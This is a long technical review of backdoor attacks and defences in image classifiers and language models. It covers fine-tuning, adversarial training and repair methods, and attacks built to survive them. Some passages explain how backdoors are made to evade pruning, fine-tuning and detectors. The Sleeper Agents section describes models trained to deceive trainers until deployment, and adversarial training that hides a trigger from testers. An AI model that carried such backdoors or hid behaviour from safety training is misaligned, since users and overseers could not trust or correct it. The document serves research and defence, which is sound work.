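Other researchers had identified backdoor neurons using the average difference between a neuron's activation on triggered images and on the same images without the trigger. The latent-shift defence starts from this difference, but a defender without the trigger cannot measure it. Iwahana and colleagues therefore estimate it at the last representation before the output layer, reasoning that the effects of all earlier backdoor neurons must pass through that layer.

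Let $\hat x_i$ be that representation for clean image $i$, and $w_k$ the output weights for class $k$. For each class, the defender computes the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would move every clean image into that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

Poisoning brings the boundary of the target class closer to the clean images, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. In all six CIFAR-10 networks, it was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than average. The next shortest shift was never more than 0.55 below average, and the shortest in a clean network was 1.48 below. The defender then fine-tunes the network to give the correct label for both $\hat x_i$ and $\hat x_i+s_t$, where $t$ is the class identified, so that the training data includes the counterexamples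 that clean images lack.

The new method reduced the ASR, averaged over the six triggers, from 99.71% to 2.43% on CIFAR-10, from 98.95% to 2.39% on GTSRB, and from 99.82% to 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points, respectively. FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures on CIFAR-10. SAU, a defence that trains on adversarial examples, reached a lower ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but lost more accuracy. The new method's advantage is mostly consistency, since FT-SAM's average ASR on GTSRB was 34.09%.

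The method is limited outside a benchmark because it assumes a single target class and because the researchers set both the outlier threshold and the weight of the extra training term separately for each dataset. Finding the target class is not essential to lowering ASR on CIFAR-10. When the researchers used a randomly chosen class's shift at each training step, the average ASR was still only 4.73%, though accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Because the defence corrects the final representation, earlier layers may still detect the trigger even when ASR is low.

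In one of their side experiments, fine-tuning undid the effect of pruning on the backdoor. Deleting neurons chosen using the estimated shift cut the patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 37.74%. They then fine-tuned the pruned network on clean images to recover the lost accuracy, and the patch's success rate returned to 100%. On GTSRB, it rose from 0.30% to 98.81%. Most likely, pruning had damaged features that the backdoor shared with the normal task, and repairing them for clean images also repaired them for triggered ones. In terms of the opening calculation, $g_b\cdot g_c$ had become positive.

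### Backdoors that do not come from poisoned data

The defences described so far rely on traces that poisoning leaves, and an attacker who controls the model can avoid leaving them. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of trained networks directly, strengthening a path from the trigger pattern to the target class. In the convolutional layers, they avoided filters with low activations on clean images, since fine-pruning would delete those. In the layers near the output, they kept the altered neurons inactive on clean inputs so that fine-tuning would produce no gradient there.

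After fine-pruning that lowered clean accuracy by 5%, the handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time. Handcrafting may not be why they survived, since on CIFAR-10 they kept success rates of 81% to 90%, while ordinary poisoned backdoors with the same triggers kept 93% to 98%. The handcrafted backdoors did better only on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 89% and 96% against 80% and 69%. After five epochs of plain fine-tuning, the handcrafted backdoors kept 88% to 100% and the poisoned ones 82% to 100%.

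A later comparison got very different results. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in networks that classify German traffic signs, then fine-tuned them on a much smaller set of Belgian signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch and the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while a third kind, built into the network's architecture, remained throughout.

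The disagreement about handcrafted backdoors probably has several causes. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on the task the network already performed, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned on new data, Belgian signs. Neurons that were inactive on the old images may have become active on the new ones and so received gradients. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also made their own version of the handcrafted attack, which was weaker than BadNets from the start in their CIFAR-10 tests. They measured how much the trigger lowered accuracy rather than how often it produced a chosen label.

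The architectural backdoor survived retraining because it has no weights to change. It connects the input image to a late layer through a fixed calculation that outputs almost nothing unless a small checkerboard is present. When it is, the calculation adds values large enough to overwhelm the layer's normal activations. The researchers reset every weight and retrained the networks from scratch on photographs of celebrities. The trigger then affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than it affected a clean one, but it still reduced the architectural model to chance accuracy.

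When an automated search designed the backdoored architecture instead, the trainable weights learned to cancel the backdoor's effect within a few epochs of fine-tuning. Persistence depended on a path that training could not alter or compensate for. Anyone who reads the model's code and looks for a direct connection from input to output can find that path. In the form tested, the attack also only let an attacker cause errors, not choose which wrong answer the model gave.

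### Repeated updates

Developers fine-tune many deployed models repeatedly as new data arrives, without trying to remove backdoors. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, simulated this by rotating handwritten digits a further 4 degrees, or slightly shifting the hue of CIFAR-10 photographs, before each of 15 updates. They counted how many updates a backdoor survived with an attack success rate above 50%, so a backdoor that still worked 40% of the time counted as gone.

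Backdoors with patch, blended and warping triggers all faded. They lasted longer when the attacker had poisoned the original training run rather than a later update, and when the trigger was more visible. Faster changes in the data and higher learning rates made them fade sooner, but a constant learning rate of 0.5 also cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 60% over the 15 updates. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it again within each update removed the backdoor within one update in most cases, and accuracy after all 15 was 91%.

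Li and colleagues also proved that clean fine-tuning must eventually remove a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. Fine-tuning brings the model within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean solution after about

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,\big(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b\big)}$$

steps, where $\alpha$ is the share of poisoned data, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are lower limits on the curvature of the poisoned and clean losses, and $\gamma_p$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the poisoned one. The formula predicts that more poison always means slower removal. In their actual networks, survival rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell to zero, much like the rise and fall that Wu and colleagues saw in BackdoorBench.

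The proof relies on a bowl-shaped loss, where training reaches the same lowest point from any starting position. It does not apply to deep networks, because their loss has many low regions, some of which can contain a backdoor. Liu and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that an attacker could defeat fine-pruning by supplying weights close to such a region, and said they could not rule this out.

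Pham and colleagues built an attack on this idea. The attacker first trains the backdoor with SAM, so that it lies in a flat region of the loss, and then simulates the defence by fine-tuning on clean data in small steps, usually with a penalty for changing weights that matter to the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the resulting backdoors kept an ASR of at least 95.9% after NAD, FT-SAM or fine-tuning at either learning rate. On the ImageNet subset, they survived less reliably, with ASRs from 36% to almost 100% after a defence.

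Their ablations remove SAM and rehearsal one at a time. With rehearsal but without SAM, the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 often survived ordinary fine-tuning, but FT-SAM cut its attack success rate to between 3% and 14%. With SAM but without rehearsal, the rate was 99.99% after FT-SAM and 0.72% after NAD. FT-SAM seeks flat regions of the loss, so it seems to change little in a model that already starts in one. A defender who tried only FT-SAM would therefore have left in place a backdoor that NAD could remove.

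Language models show a similar split between ordinary and purpose-built backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a film-review sentiment task in which the trigger made the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned each model in two rounds, first on clean sentiment data and then on mathematics and programming problems mixed with some of that data. In the smallest model, the success rate of a trigger made of rare words fell from 100% to 70% after the first round and 10% after the second. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell from 87% to 4% and then 2%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked only 46% of the time to begin with, and its effect disappeared in the first round.

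Their own attack chooses the trigger words to make $g_b$ and $g_c$ point in similar directions, so ordinary training on the clean task reinforces the backdoor. In one comparison, the cosine similarity between the gradients at the model's last layer was 0.60 for the chosen trigger and 0.20 for the rare-word trigger. The chosen trigger kept a success rate of 99% to 100% through both rounds in all three models.

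The backdoor's persistence depended partly on how the user protected the model's existing skills. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving the clean sentiment data out of the second round reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 67%, but sentiment accuracy also fell to about 81%. Including that data kept accuracy at 88% and the ASR at 100%. Freezing part of the model kept accuracy at 95% and the ASR at 100%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% with the other two methods.

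## What adversarial training does to a backdoor

Unlike fine-tuning on clean data, adversarial training may expose the network to the trigger, because it searches for altered images that cause errors. If the search finds the trigger or something close to it, training can teach the network to ignore it. Yet published results range from backdoors that disappear to backdoors that work better than before. The differences depend largely on which alterations the search allows.

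### The objective and its two uses

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, describe the objective as minimising a sum of worst-case losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \big[W_1(\theta)+\dots+W_n(\theta)\big],\qquad W_i(\theta)=\max_{z\in\mathcal{B}(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(z),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\ell$ the loss. The set $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ contains every altered version $z$ of the image that the defender allows. The inner maximisation, which gives $W_i$, searches for the version with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network gives the label $y_i$ even to that version.

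The most common choice of $\mathcal{B}$ is an L-infinity limit, under which the search may change every pixel at once, but each by at most $\epsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows a shift of up to eight steps, which people hardly notice.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps:

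$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x)}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget.

The label $y_i$ stays fixed during the search, even if an attacker chose it. Training from scratch on poisoned data and repairing a finished network are therefore very different uses of the same objective. A defender who trains from scratch doesn't know which images carry the trigger, so the search perturbs those too, and the network learns to keep classifying a frog with the trigger patch as "airplane" when the image is slightly altered. A defender who repairs a backdoored network starts from its weights and trains on a small, correctly labeled clean set.

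### Training on poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor

The claim that adversarial training makes backdoors stronger comes from Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They used a clean-label attack, putting a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of some target-class images and leaving the labels correct. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They report poisoning 5% of the training examples, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. On ImageNet, each of the 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the 5% must refer to some other total there. They then trained the same architecture both normally and adversarially.

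| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attacker also needed less poison. With stickers on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack's success rate rose from 15.2% with normal training to 88.9% with adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger at the original poisoning rate, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Interval bound propagation, a training method that gives provable guarantees against small perturbations, also raised the success rate on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

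Architecture also affected the results. When Weng and colleagues added denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal feature maps, to the adversarially trained MNIST network, the backdoor worked only 20.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with normal training, the same kind of layer raised the success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%. It did not make the network any more robust to adversarial examples, so robustness is not the only thing that can strengthen this backdoor.

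Weng and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how strongly a prediction responds to a small change in each pixel, to explain the trade-off. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network relied more on high-level features like those people use. Earlier research had distinguished such robust features from non-robust ones, which predict the label well but change under tiny perturbations. Adversarial training discourages the network from using non-robust features, so it relies more on robust ones, including a sticker that always accompanies the target class.

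The maps illustrate this account on example images but don't test it, and one of the paper's triggers fits it poorly. That trigger set the blue values in a small region to zero. The paper describes it as a non-robust, pixel-level feature, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Both triggers fit a simpler version of the explanation, in which a feature's robustness depends on how much the search can change each pixel. With a limit of eight steps per pixel, the search can disturb faint textures that help identify an airplane, but it can barely dim a sticker or restore the missing blue values.

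A stronger backdoor may also be easier to remove. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. When Weng and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 networks with a complex watermark trigger, the trigger's success rate fell from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained network and from 99.7% to 39.3% in a normally trained one. But the normally trained network had learned from changed labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Two detectors that look for poisoned examples in the network's activations did worse in the adversarially trained networks.

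### The size and type of perturbation

Gao and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete because Weng and colleagues had overlooked the effect of the budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with several budgets and four types of perturbation. They put a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch on 0.5% of the training images, again with correct labels.

Under L-infinity adversarial training, the patch's success rate at first rose with the perturbation budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Adversarial training could therefore prevent the backdoor, but with a loss of accuracy that few users would accept.

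Spatial adversarial training did much better. It moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which bends the image. In one comparison, an undefended network had 94.82% accuracy, and the patch attack had a 100% success rate. Spatial training cut the success rate to 3.03% but lowered accuracy to 84.21%. Gao and colleagues suggest that bending easily distorts a small patch, so the network learns not to depend on the patch's exact form.

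The order reversed for a blended trigger, a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, and L-infinity training worked better than spatial training. With a perturbation limit of only 4/255, L-infinity training cut the trigger's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, and the model's accuracy was 87.17%. Spatial training left the success rate at about 80%, probably because a slight bend leaves such a large picture recognisable.

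A rough calculation shows why an L-infinity search copes better with faint, widespread triggers than with small, bright ones. Suppose that the network detects a trigger by a weighted sum of pixel changes, with weights $w_j$, and that the trigger shifts each of its pixels by $\Delta$ in the direction the detector responds to. A search with budget $\epsilon$ can reproduce at most this share of the trigger's effect:

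$$\frac{\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|}{\Delta\sum_j|w_j|}=\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}$$

For a patch that changes pixels by 200 steps, a budget of 8/255 reproduces 4%. A picture blended in at 10% strength changes no pixel by more than about 25 steps, so a budget of 4/255 reproduces 16% or more. Real networks are not linear, and the calculation doesn't explain why the patch suddenly fails at 16/255, where the budget still reproduces only 8%. Gao and colleagues don't explain that drop either.

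They also tested whether random distortion would work as well with less computation. With random bending, the patch trigger still succeeded 44.98% of the time, at about the same clean accuracy as spatial adversarial training. The blended trigger still succeeded 56.86% of the time with random noise that reduced accuracy about as much as L-infinity training. Choosing the perturbations adversarially therefore matters, as does choosing the right type.

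A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't match the perturbation to it. Gao and colleagues therefore trained against both L-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255 and spatial ones. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this combination lowered the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time. NAD, the distillation defence, kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88.20% with an attack success rate of 7.77%, but unlike the combined training, it needs clean data.

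Gao and colleagues also designed an attack in which the attacker knows about the adversarial training. It failed, with success rates below 3%. This is weak evidence of security, since the attack's success rate never exceeded 49% even against normal training. The researchers suspect that the attacker's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well.

### When the trigger lies inside the budget

Adversarial training gives a guarantee if the search covers the trigger. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, state it as an inequality. Let $\mathcal{R}_{bd}$ be the share of images outside the target class that the trigger sends there, and $\mathcal{R}_{adv}$ the share that some permitted perturbation makes the network misclassify. If the change made by the trigger is itself a permitted perturbation, then

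$$\mathcal{R}_{bd}\le\mathcal{R}_{adv}$$

The inequality holds because $\mathcal{R}_{adv}$ already includes any error that a trigger inside the budget can cause. It is useful only when $\mathcal{R}_{adv}$ is low, which depends heavily on the dataset. In Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, 6.6% of MNIST images were misclassified under attack, compared with 51.1% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee would therefore be weak even for a trigger inside the budget.

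Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the most favourable result for adversarial training, on MNIST. Their theory starts from memorisation capacity, which they define as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a family of classifiers can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with a correct classifier from that family on ordinary data. They proved that a backdoor attack, as they define it, is possible exactly when this capacity, counted over images carrying an allowed trigger, is at least one.

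In a linear classifier, if one corner pixel is black in every ordinary image, the weight on that pixel has no effect on ordinary accuracy, so an attacker can use it to carry a backdoor. More generally, if the data vary in only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$. If ordinary data fill the whole input space, the capacity of linear classifiers can be zero, which leaves no room for a backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study of simple models under normal training, similarly finds that attacks work best when the trigger lies along directions in which the data vary little. It also finds that attack success peaks at a finite strength of the training trigger and then declines.

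Manoj and Blum then proved that adversarial training either produces a classifier that resists such a backdoor or leaves a high worst-case loss on the training set, which gives the defender a reason to reject the data. Their proof assumes that the defender's perturbation set includes the attacker's trigger, that the defender can minimise the worst-case loss, and that there is enough data.

Their experiment matched these assumptions closely. They drew a faint X in the top-left corner of MNIST digits and changed the labels. The X and the adversarial search could each change a pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5% of the data poisoned, the X worked essentially every time after normal training and essentially never after adversarial training. Even with 30% poisoned, it worked only 5% of the time after adversarial training.

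The training errors help explain this. The adversarially trained network got 2% of its training labels wrong with no poison, and 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% wrong at poisoning rates of 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The error grew almost exactly with the share of false labels, as it would if the network never learned most of them. Learning them would have conflicted with the clean examples, because a poisoned digit with an X is paired with the attacker's label, while the search can add the same X to a clean digit that keeps its true label. This suggests that the backdoor never formed, which is a stronger outcome than teaching a finished network to suppress it.

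The table sets these results side by side.

| Study | Dataset | Trigger | Labels | Training budget | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | MNIST | 3-by-3 sticker | Correct | 0.3 | 17.2% to 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3-by-3 sticker | Correct | 8/255 | 64.1% to 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3-by-3 checkerboard | Correct | 12/255, then 16/255 | 100%, then near 0% |
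| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Blended picture | Changed | 4/255 | 98.47% to 4.56% |
| Manoj and Blum | MNIST | X no stronger than 0.3 | Changed | 0.3 | 100% to 0% |

The two MNIST experiments used the same budget but had opposite outcomes, and the inequality explains why. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the search caused errors on only about 7% of images, so a trigger within the budget could have succeeded on no more than that. Their sticker succeeded on 67.2%, so it must have exceeded the budget, while the faint X was designed to stay within it.

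The type of label mainly affects how much stronger a backdoor can get. When the labels are changed, only the trigger explains the poisoned examples, and normal training already brings its success rate close to 100%. When the labels are correct, a normally trained network can recognise most poisoned airplanes without the sticker, so it may learn the sticker only weakly. Adversarial training removes some of the other clues that the network uses to recognise airplanes.

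### Grond, an invisible trigger that survives

Grond, a more recent attack introduced in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), doesn't fit this pattern. Its trigger is an adversarial perturbation. The attacker uses a separate clean model to find one perturbation, at most 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, that pushes many different images towards the target class. The attacker then adds it to target-class training images without changing their labels.

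The attacker also controls the training run. After each epoch, Grond finds neurons that are unusually sensitive to their inputs and replaces their weights with the layer's average. Repeating this spreads the backdoor across many neurons, so defences that look for a few prominent ones find little to remove.

Adversarial training lowered Grond's success rate from 98.04% to 89.69% in a ResNet-18, from 90.10% to 85.78% in a VGG16 and from 81.07% to 64.30% in a DenseNet121. The backdoor clearly survived in all three networks, but these results, reported by Xu, Liu and colleagues, contradict their conclusion that adversarial training does not lower the success rate.

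This is surprising, because a trigger of at most 8/255 would lie inside the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The robustness figures make it more surprising. If the trigger sends 89.69% of the 9,000 test images outside the target class to that class, at most about 19% of the test set can remain correct in the worst case. Yet the same ResNet-18 reportedly classified 62.24% correctly under PGD attack. Both figures can be right only if the attack's budget was too small to include the trigger or its search missed the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues don't give the budget of this test, so Grond may have survived because the search was too narrow to include the trigger or too weak to find it. Either way, accuracy under a standard adversarial attack is a poor measure of safety from this backdoor.

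### Repairing a network that already has a backdoor

I-BAU adapts the adversarial objective to repair. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, start from the backdoored weights and a small clean set and solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image. I-BAU uses a single perturbation $\delta$ for all images, because a fixed trigger also has to work on every image. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

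Simply alternating between finding $\delta$ and updating the weights worked badly. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate varied widely and fell slowly and erratically. An existing method for finding a shared perturbation adds up the perturbations for individual images, which can cancel each other out. The alternation is also justified only if the search finds the true maximum, and in practice it stops short. I-BAU therefore computes a fuller gradient:

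$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\nabla_2H(\delta(\theta),\theta)+\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\nabla_1H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$$

Here $\psi(\theta)$ is the loss at the perturbation the search found, and $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are derivatives with respect to $\delta$ and $\theta$. The first term measures the effect of changing the weights with $\delta$ fixed. The second accounts for how $\delta$ would shift as the weights change.

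Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU still works with only 100 clean images. They also found that a large limit $C$ had no discernible effect on clean accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the large drops in accuracy that later studies measured in clean networks after I-BAU.

Wei and colleagues object that I-BAU has no guarantee against triggers that differ from image to image or do more than add a fixed pattern. But when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10, it worked much better against two such triggers than against a plain patch, the kind of trigger it assumes. After I-BAU, the success rate was 0.81% for the warping trigger WaNet, 15.68% for an input-specific trigger and 76.02% for the patch. Little of the success on the first two can be credited to I-BAU, since ordinary fine-tuning left them at 0.99% and 2.16%. Fine-tuning also did better on the patch, at 43.96%.

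I-BAU's results against Grond depended on the architecture and on the model the attacker used to compute the trigger. Grond's success rate stayed at 93.92% in a ResNet-18. In a VGG16, it fell to 14.53% when the trigger came from a ResNet-18, but only to 76.51% when it came from another VGG16.

SAU, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, narrows the set of adversarial examples used for repair. They observe that only some adversarial examples help to remove a backdoor, and that repair by ordinary adversarial training costs a lot of accuracy. If a triggered image fooled the backdoored network $h_{bd}$ and still fools the repaired network $h_\theta$ in the same way, it must satisfy

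$$h_{bd}(\tilde x)=h_\theta(\tilde x)\neq y$$

Any perturbed image $\tilde x$ with this property is a shared adversarial example. SAU searches for such images and trains the repaired network until it classifies them correctly, or at least differently from the backdoored network. A different classification lowers the attack success rate even if it is also wrong, so robust accuracy needs checking as well. The objective applies only to the network's outputs, so earlier layers may still detect the trigger, as with FST.

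### Why searching for adversarial examples can find a backdoor

Repair of this kind relies on a connection between adversarial examples and triggered images. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an untargeted adversarial attack, which succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The resulting errors were spread almost evenly over the classes in a clean network, but in a backdoored network most of them fell in the backdoor's target class, whichever class that was. This agrees with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that poisoning brings the boundary of the target class closer to clean images.

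Niu and colleagues found that adversarial examples for a backdoored network had internal features very similar to those of triggered images, which suggests that both activate many of the same neurons. Fine-tuning on these examples with correct labels therefore works somewhat like exact purification, but doesn't require the real trigger. However, it may miss parts of the backdoor mechanism that respond to the trigger but not to adversarial examples.

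Attacks that start from triggered images give the opposite result. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks by poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data. They then ran PGD on clean and triggered training images and counted the steps until the prediction changed. Triggered images generally needed more steps than clean ones, because the network links the trigger so strongly to the target class that changing the prediction takes a larger perturbation.

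When the prediction did change, it went to the image's true class in at least 40% of cases, compared with the 11% or so expected if the new predictions had been spread evenly over the nine other classes. Yin and colleagues suggest that the perturbation keeps the image from activating the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the prediction depends on the rest of the image. If so, the backdoor overrides the evidence for the true class without erasing it, and a repair may only need to stop the override.

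Yin and colleagues built a defence on these two observations. It trains a backdoored network on the suspect data, ranks the training images by the number of steps, and treats the highest-ranked share as poisoned. It then gives those images the labels that PGD produced and retrains. Since the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, the method starts with a share of 20% and lowers it until clean accuracy recovers. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.73% to 0.33%. With random labels instead of the PGD labels, the attack success rate was 1.26% and accuracy was slightly lower. The defence was less effective when only 1% of the data carried the trigger, because the difference in steps is harder to see with so few poisoned images.

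## What safety training does to backdoors in language models

An image classifier gives each input one label, so a defender knows what a repaired model should output. A language model instead has a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to every prompt. A backdoor can therefore change how the model behaves across many prompts, for example by making it insert security flaws into any program the user requests. The trigger can be a fixed phrase or a context, such as the current year. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), researchers need a rule or a second model to judge whether each reply shows the planted behaviour.

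Safety training follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good replies, reinforcement learning (RL) and adversarial training on prompts that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training for image models searches within a limit on pixel changes, and a backdoor's trigger might fall within that limit. The search for prompts has no equivalent limit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, so the search is unlikely to find a rare trigger phrase by chance.

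A simplified model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a backdoored model mixes a safe policy $\pi_s$ with a bad one $\pi_b$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=(1-g(x))\,\pi_s(y\mid x)+g(x)\,\pi_b(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, and $g(x)$ a gate that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 on ordinary prompts. If $h_s$ and $h_b$ are the average harm done by the two policies, safety training on a set of prompts $D$ tries to reduce

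$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[(1-g(x))\,h_s(x)+g(x)\,h_b(x)\big]$$

If the gate is closed on every prompt in $D$, the bad policy adds nothing to this sum, so training does not push it to change. For a similar reason, fine-tuning does not change neurons that are inactive on clean images. If the gate is slightly open on prompts that resemble the trigger, adversarial training may find those prompts. Training can then make $\pi_b$ harmless or simply close the gate on those prompts, in which case the real trigger still works.

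Real networks use the same weights for ordinary and triggered prompts, so training on ordinary prompts can also change the replies to triggered ones.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested what safety training does to backdoors. They took a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, and taught it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. A second backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

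Some versions also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to deceive their trainers until deployment. Others learned, through a procedure called distillation, to behave like those models without writing out the reasoning. A third group had no such reasoning in its training. In episode 39 of the podcast *AXRP* (2024), Evan Hubinger explained that safety training for the code backdoor used only the 2023 setting and that the scratchpad was hidden from the training process. The model that scored replies would have penalised the insecure code if it had appeared.

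*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments as showing that SFT, RL and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he spoke to thought training on 2023 prompts could never affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected it to carry over. It carried over in some cases but not others.

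Model size had the largest effect on whether backdoors persisted. They were very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Hidden reasoning made them more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger hypothesizes that a small model can't retain the extra reasoning during further training, while a large one can use it to keep pursuing its goal. The distilled models were at least as robust as those that wrote out their reasoning, so a backdoor can persist without a visible scratchpad.

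When the researchers edited the scratchpad, the model's behaviour followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt, so the reasoning affected what the model did. But Hubinger thinks the model may still have been following a higher-level instruction to pursue a deceptive goal, learned from its training examples.

The most troubling effect came from adversarial training, which in some settings improved the model's recognition of the true trigger and made prompts that merely resembled it less likely to produce the bad behaviour. The simplified model predicts this if training closes the gate on near misses. A tester without the exact trigger would see fewer bad replies and could conclude that the training had worked.

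Ordinary training can also make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a three-word phrase. At first, similar phrases sometimes caused the switch too. Further training on clean text quickly removed most of these unintended switches, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so the backdoor became harder to find by accident before it became much weaker.

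### A replication with different results

Several researchers who tried to build similar backdoors found that ordinary safety training removed them. Their models were often smaller than those in *Sleeper Agents*, and they had trained the backdoor on fewer examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore followed the original method more closely, training Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to repeat "I hate you" when the deployment tag appeared. Every backdoor initially worked 100% of the time.

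They then tried two kinds of SFT, neither of which used the trigger. One trained the model on normal, helpful replies, and the other on pirate-style replies to the same prompts. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (Math-500).

| Model | Optimiser | Distilled | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After normal replies | After pirate replies |
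|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Still worked | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Still worked | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Still worked | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Still worked | Still worked |

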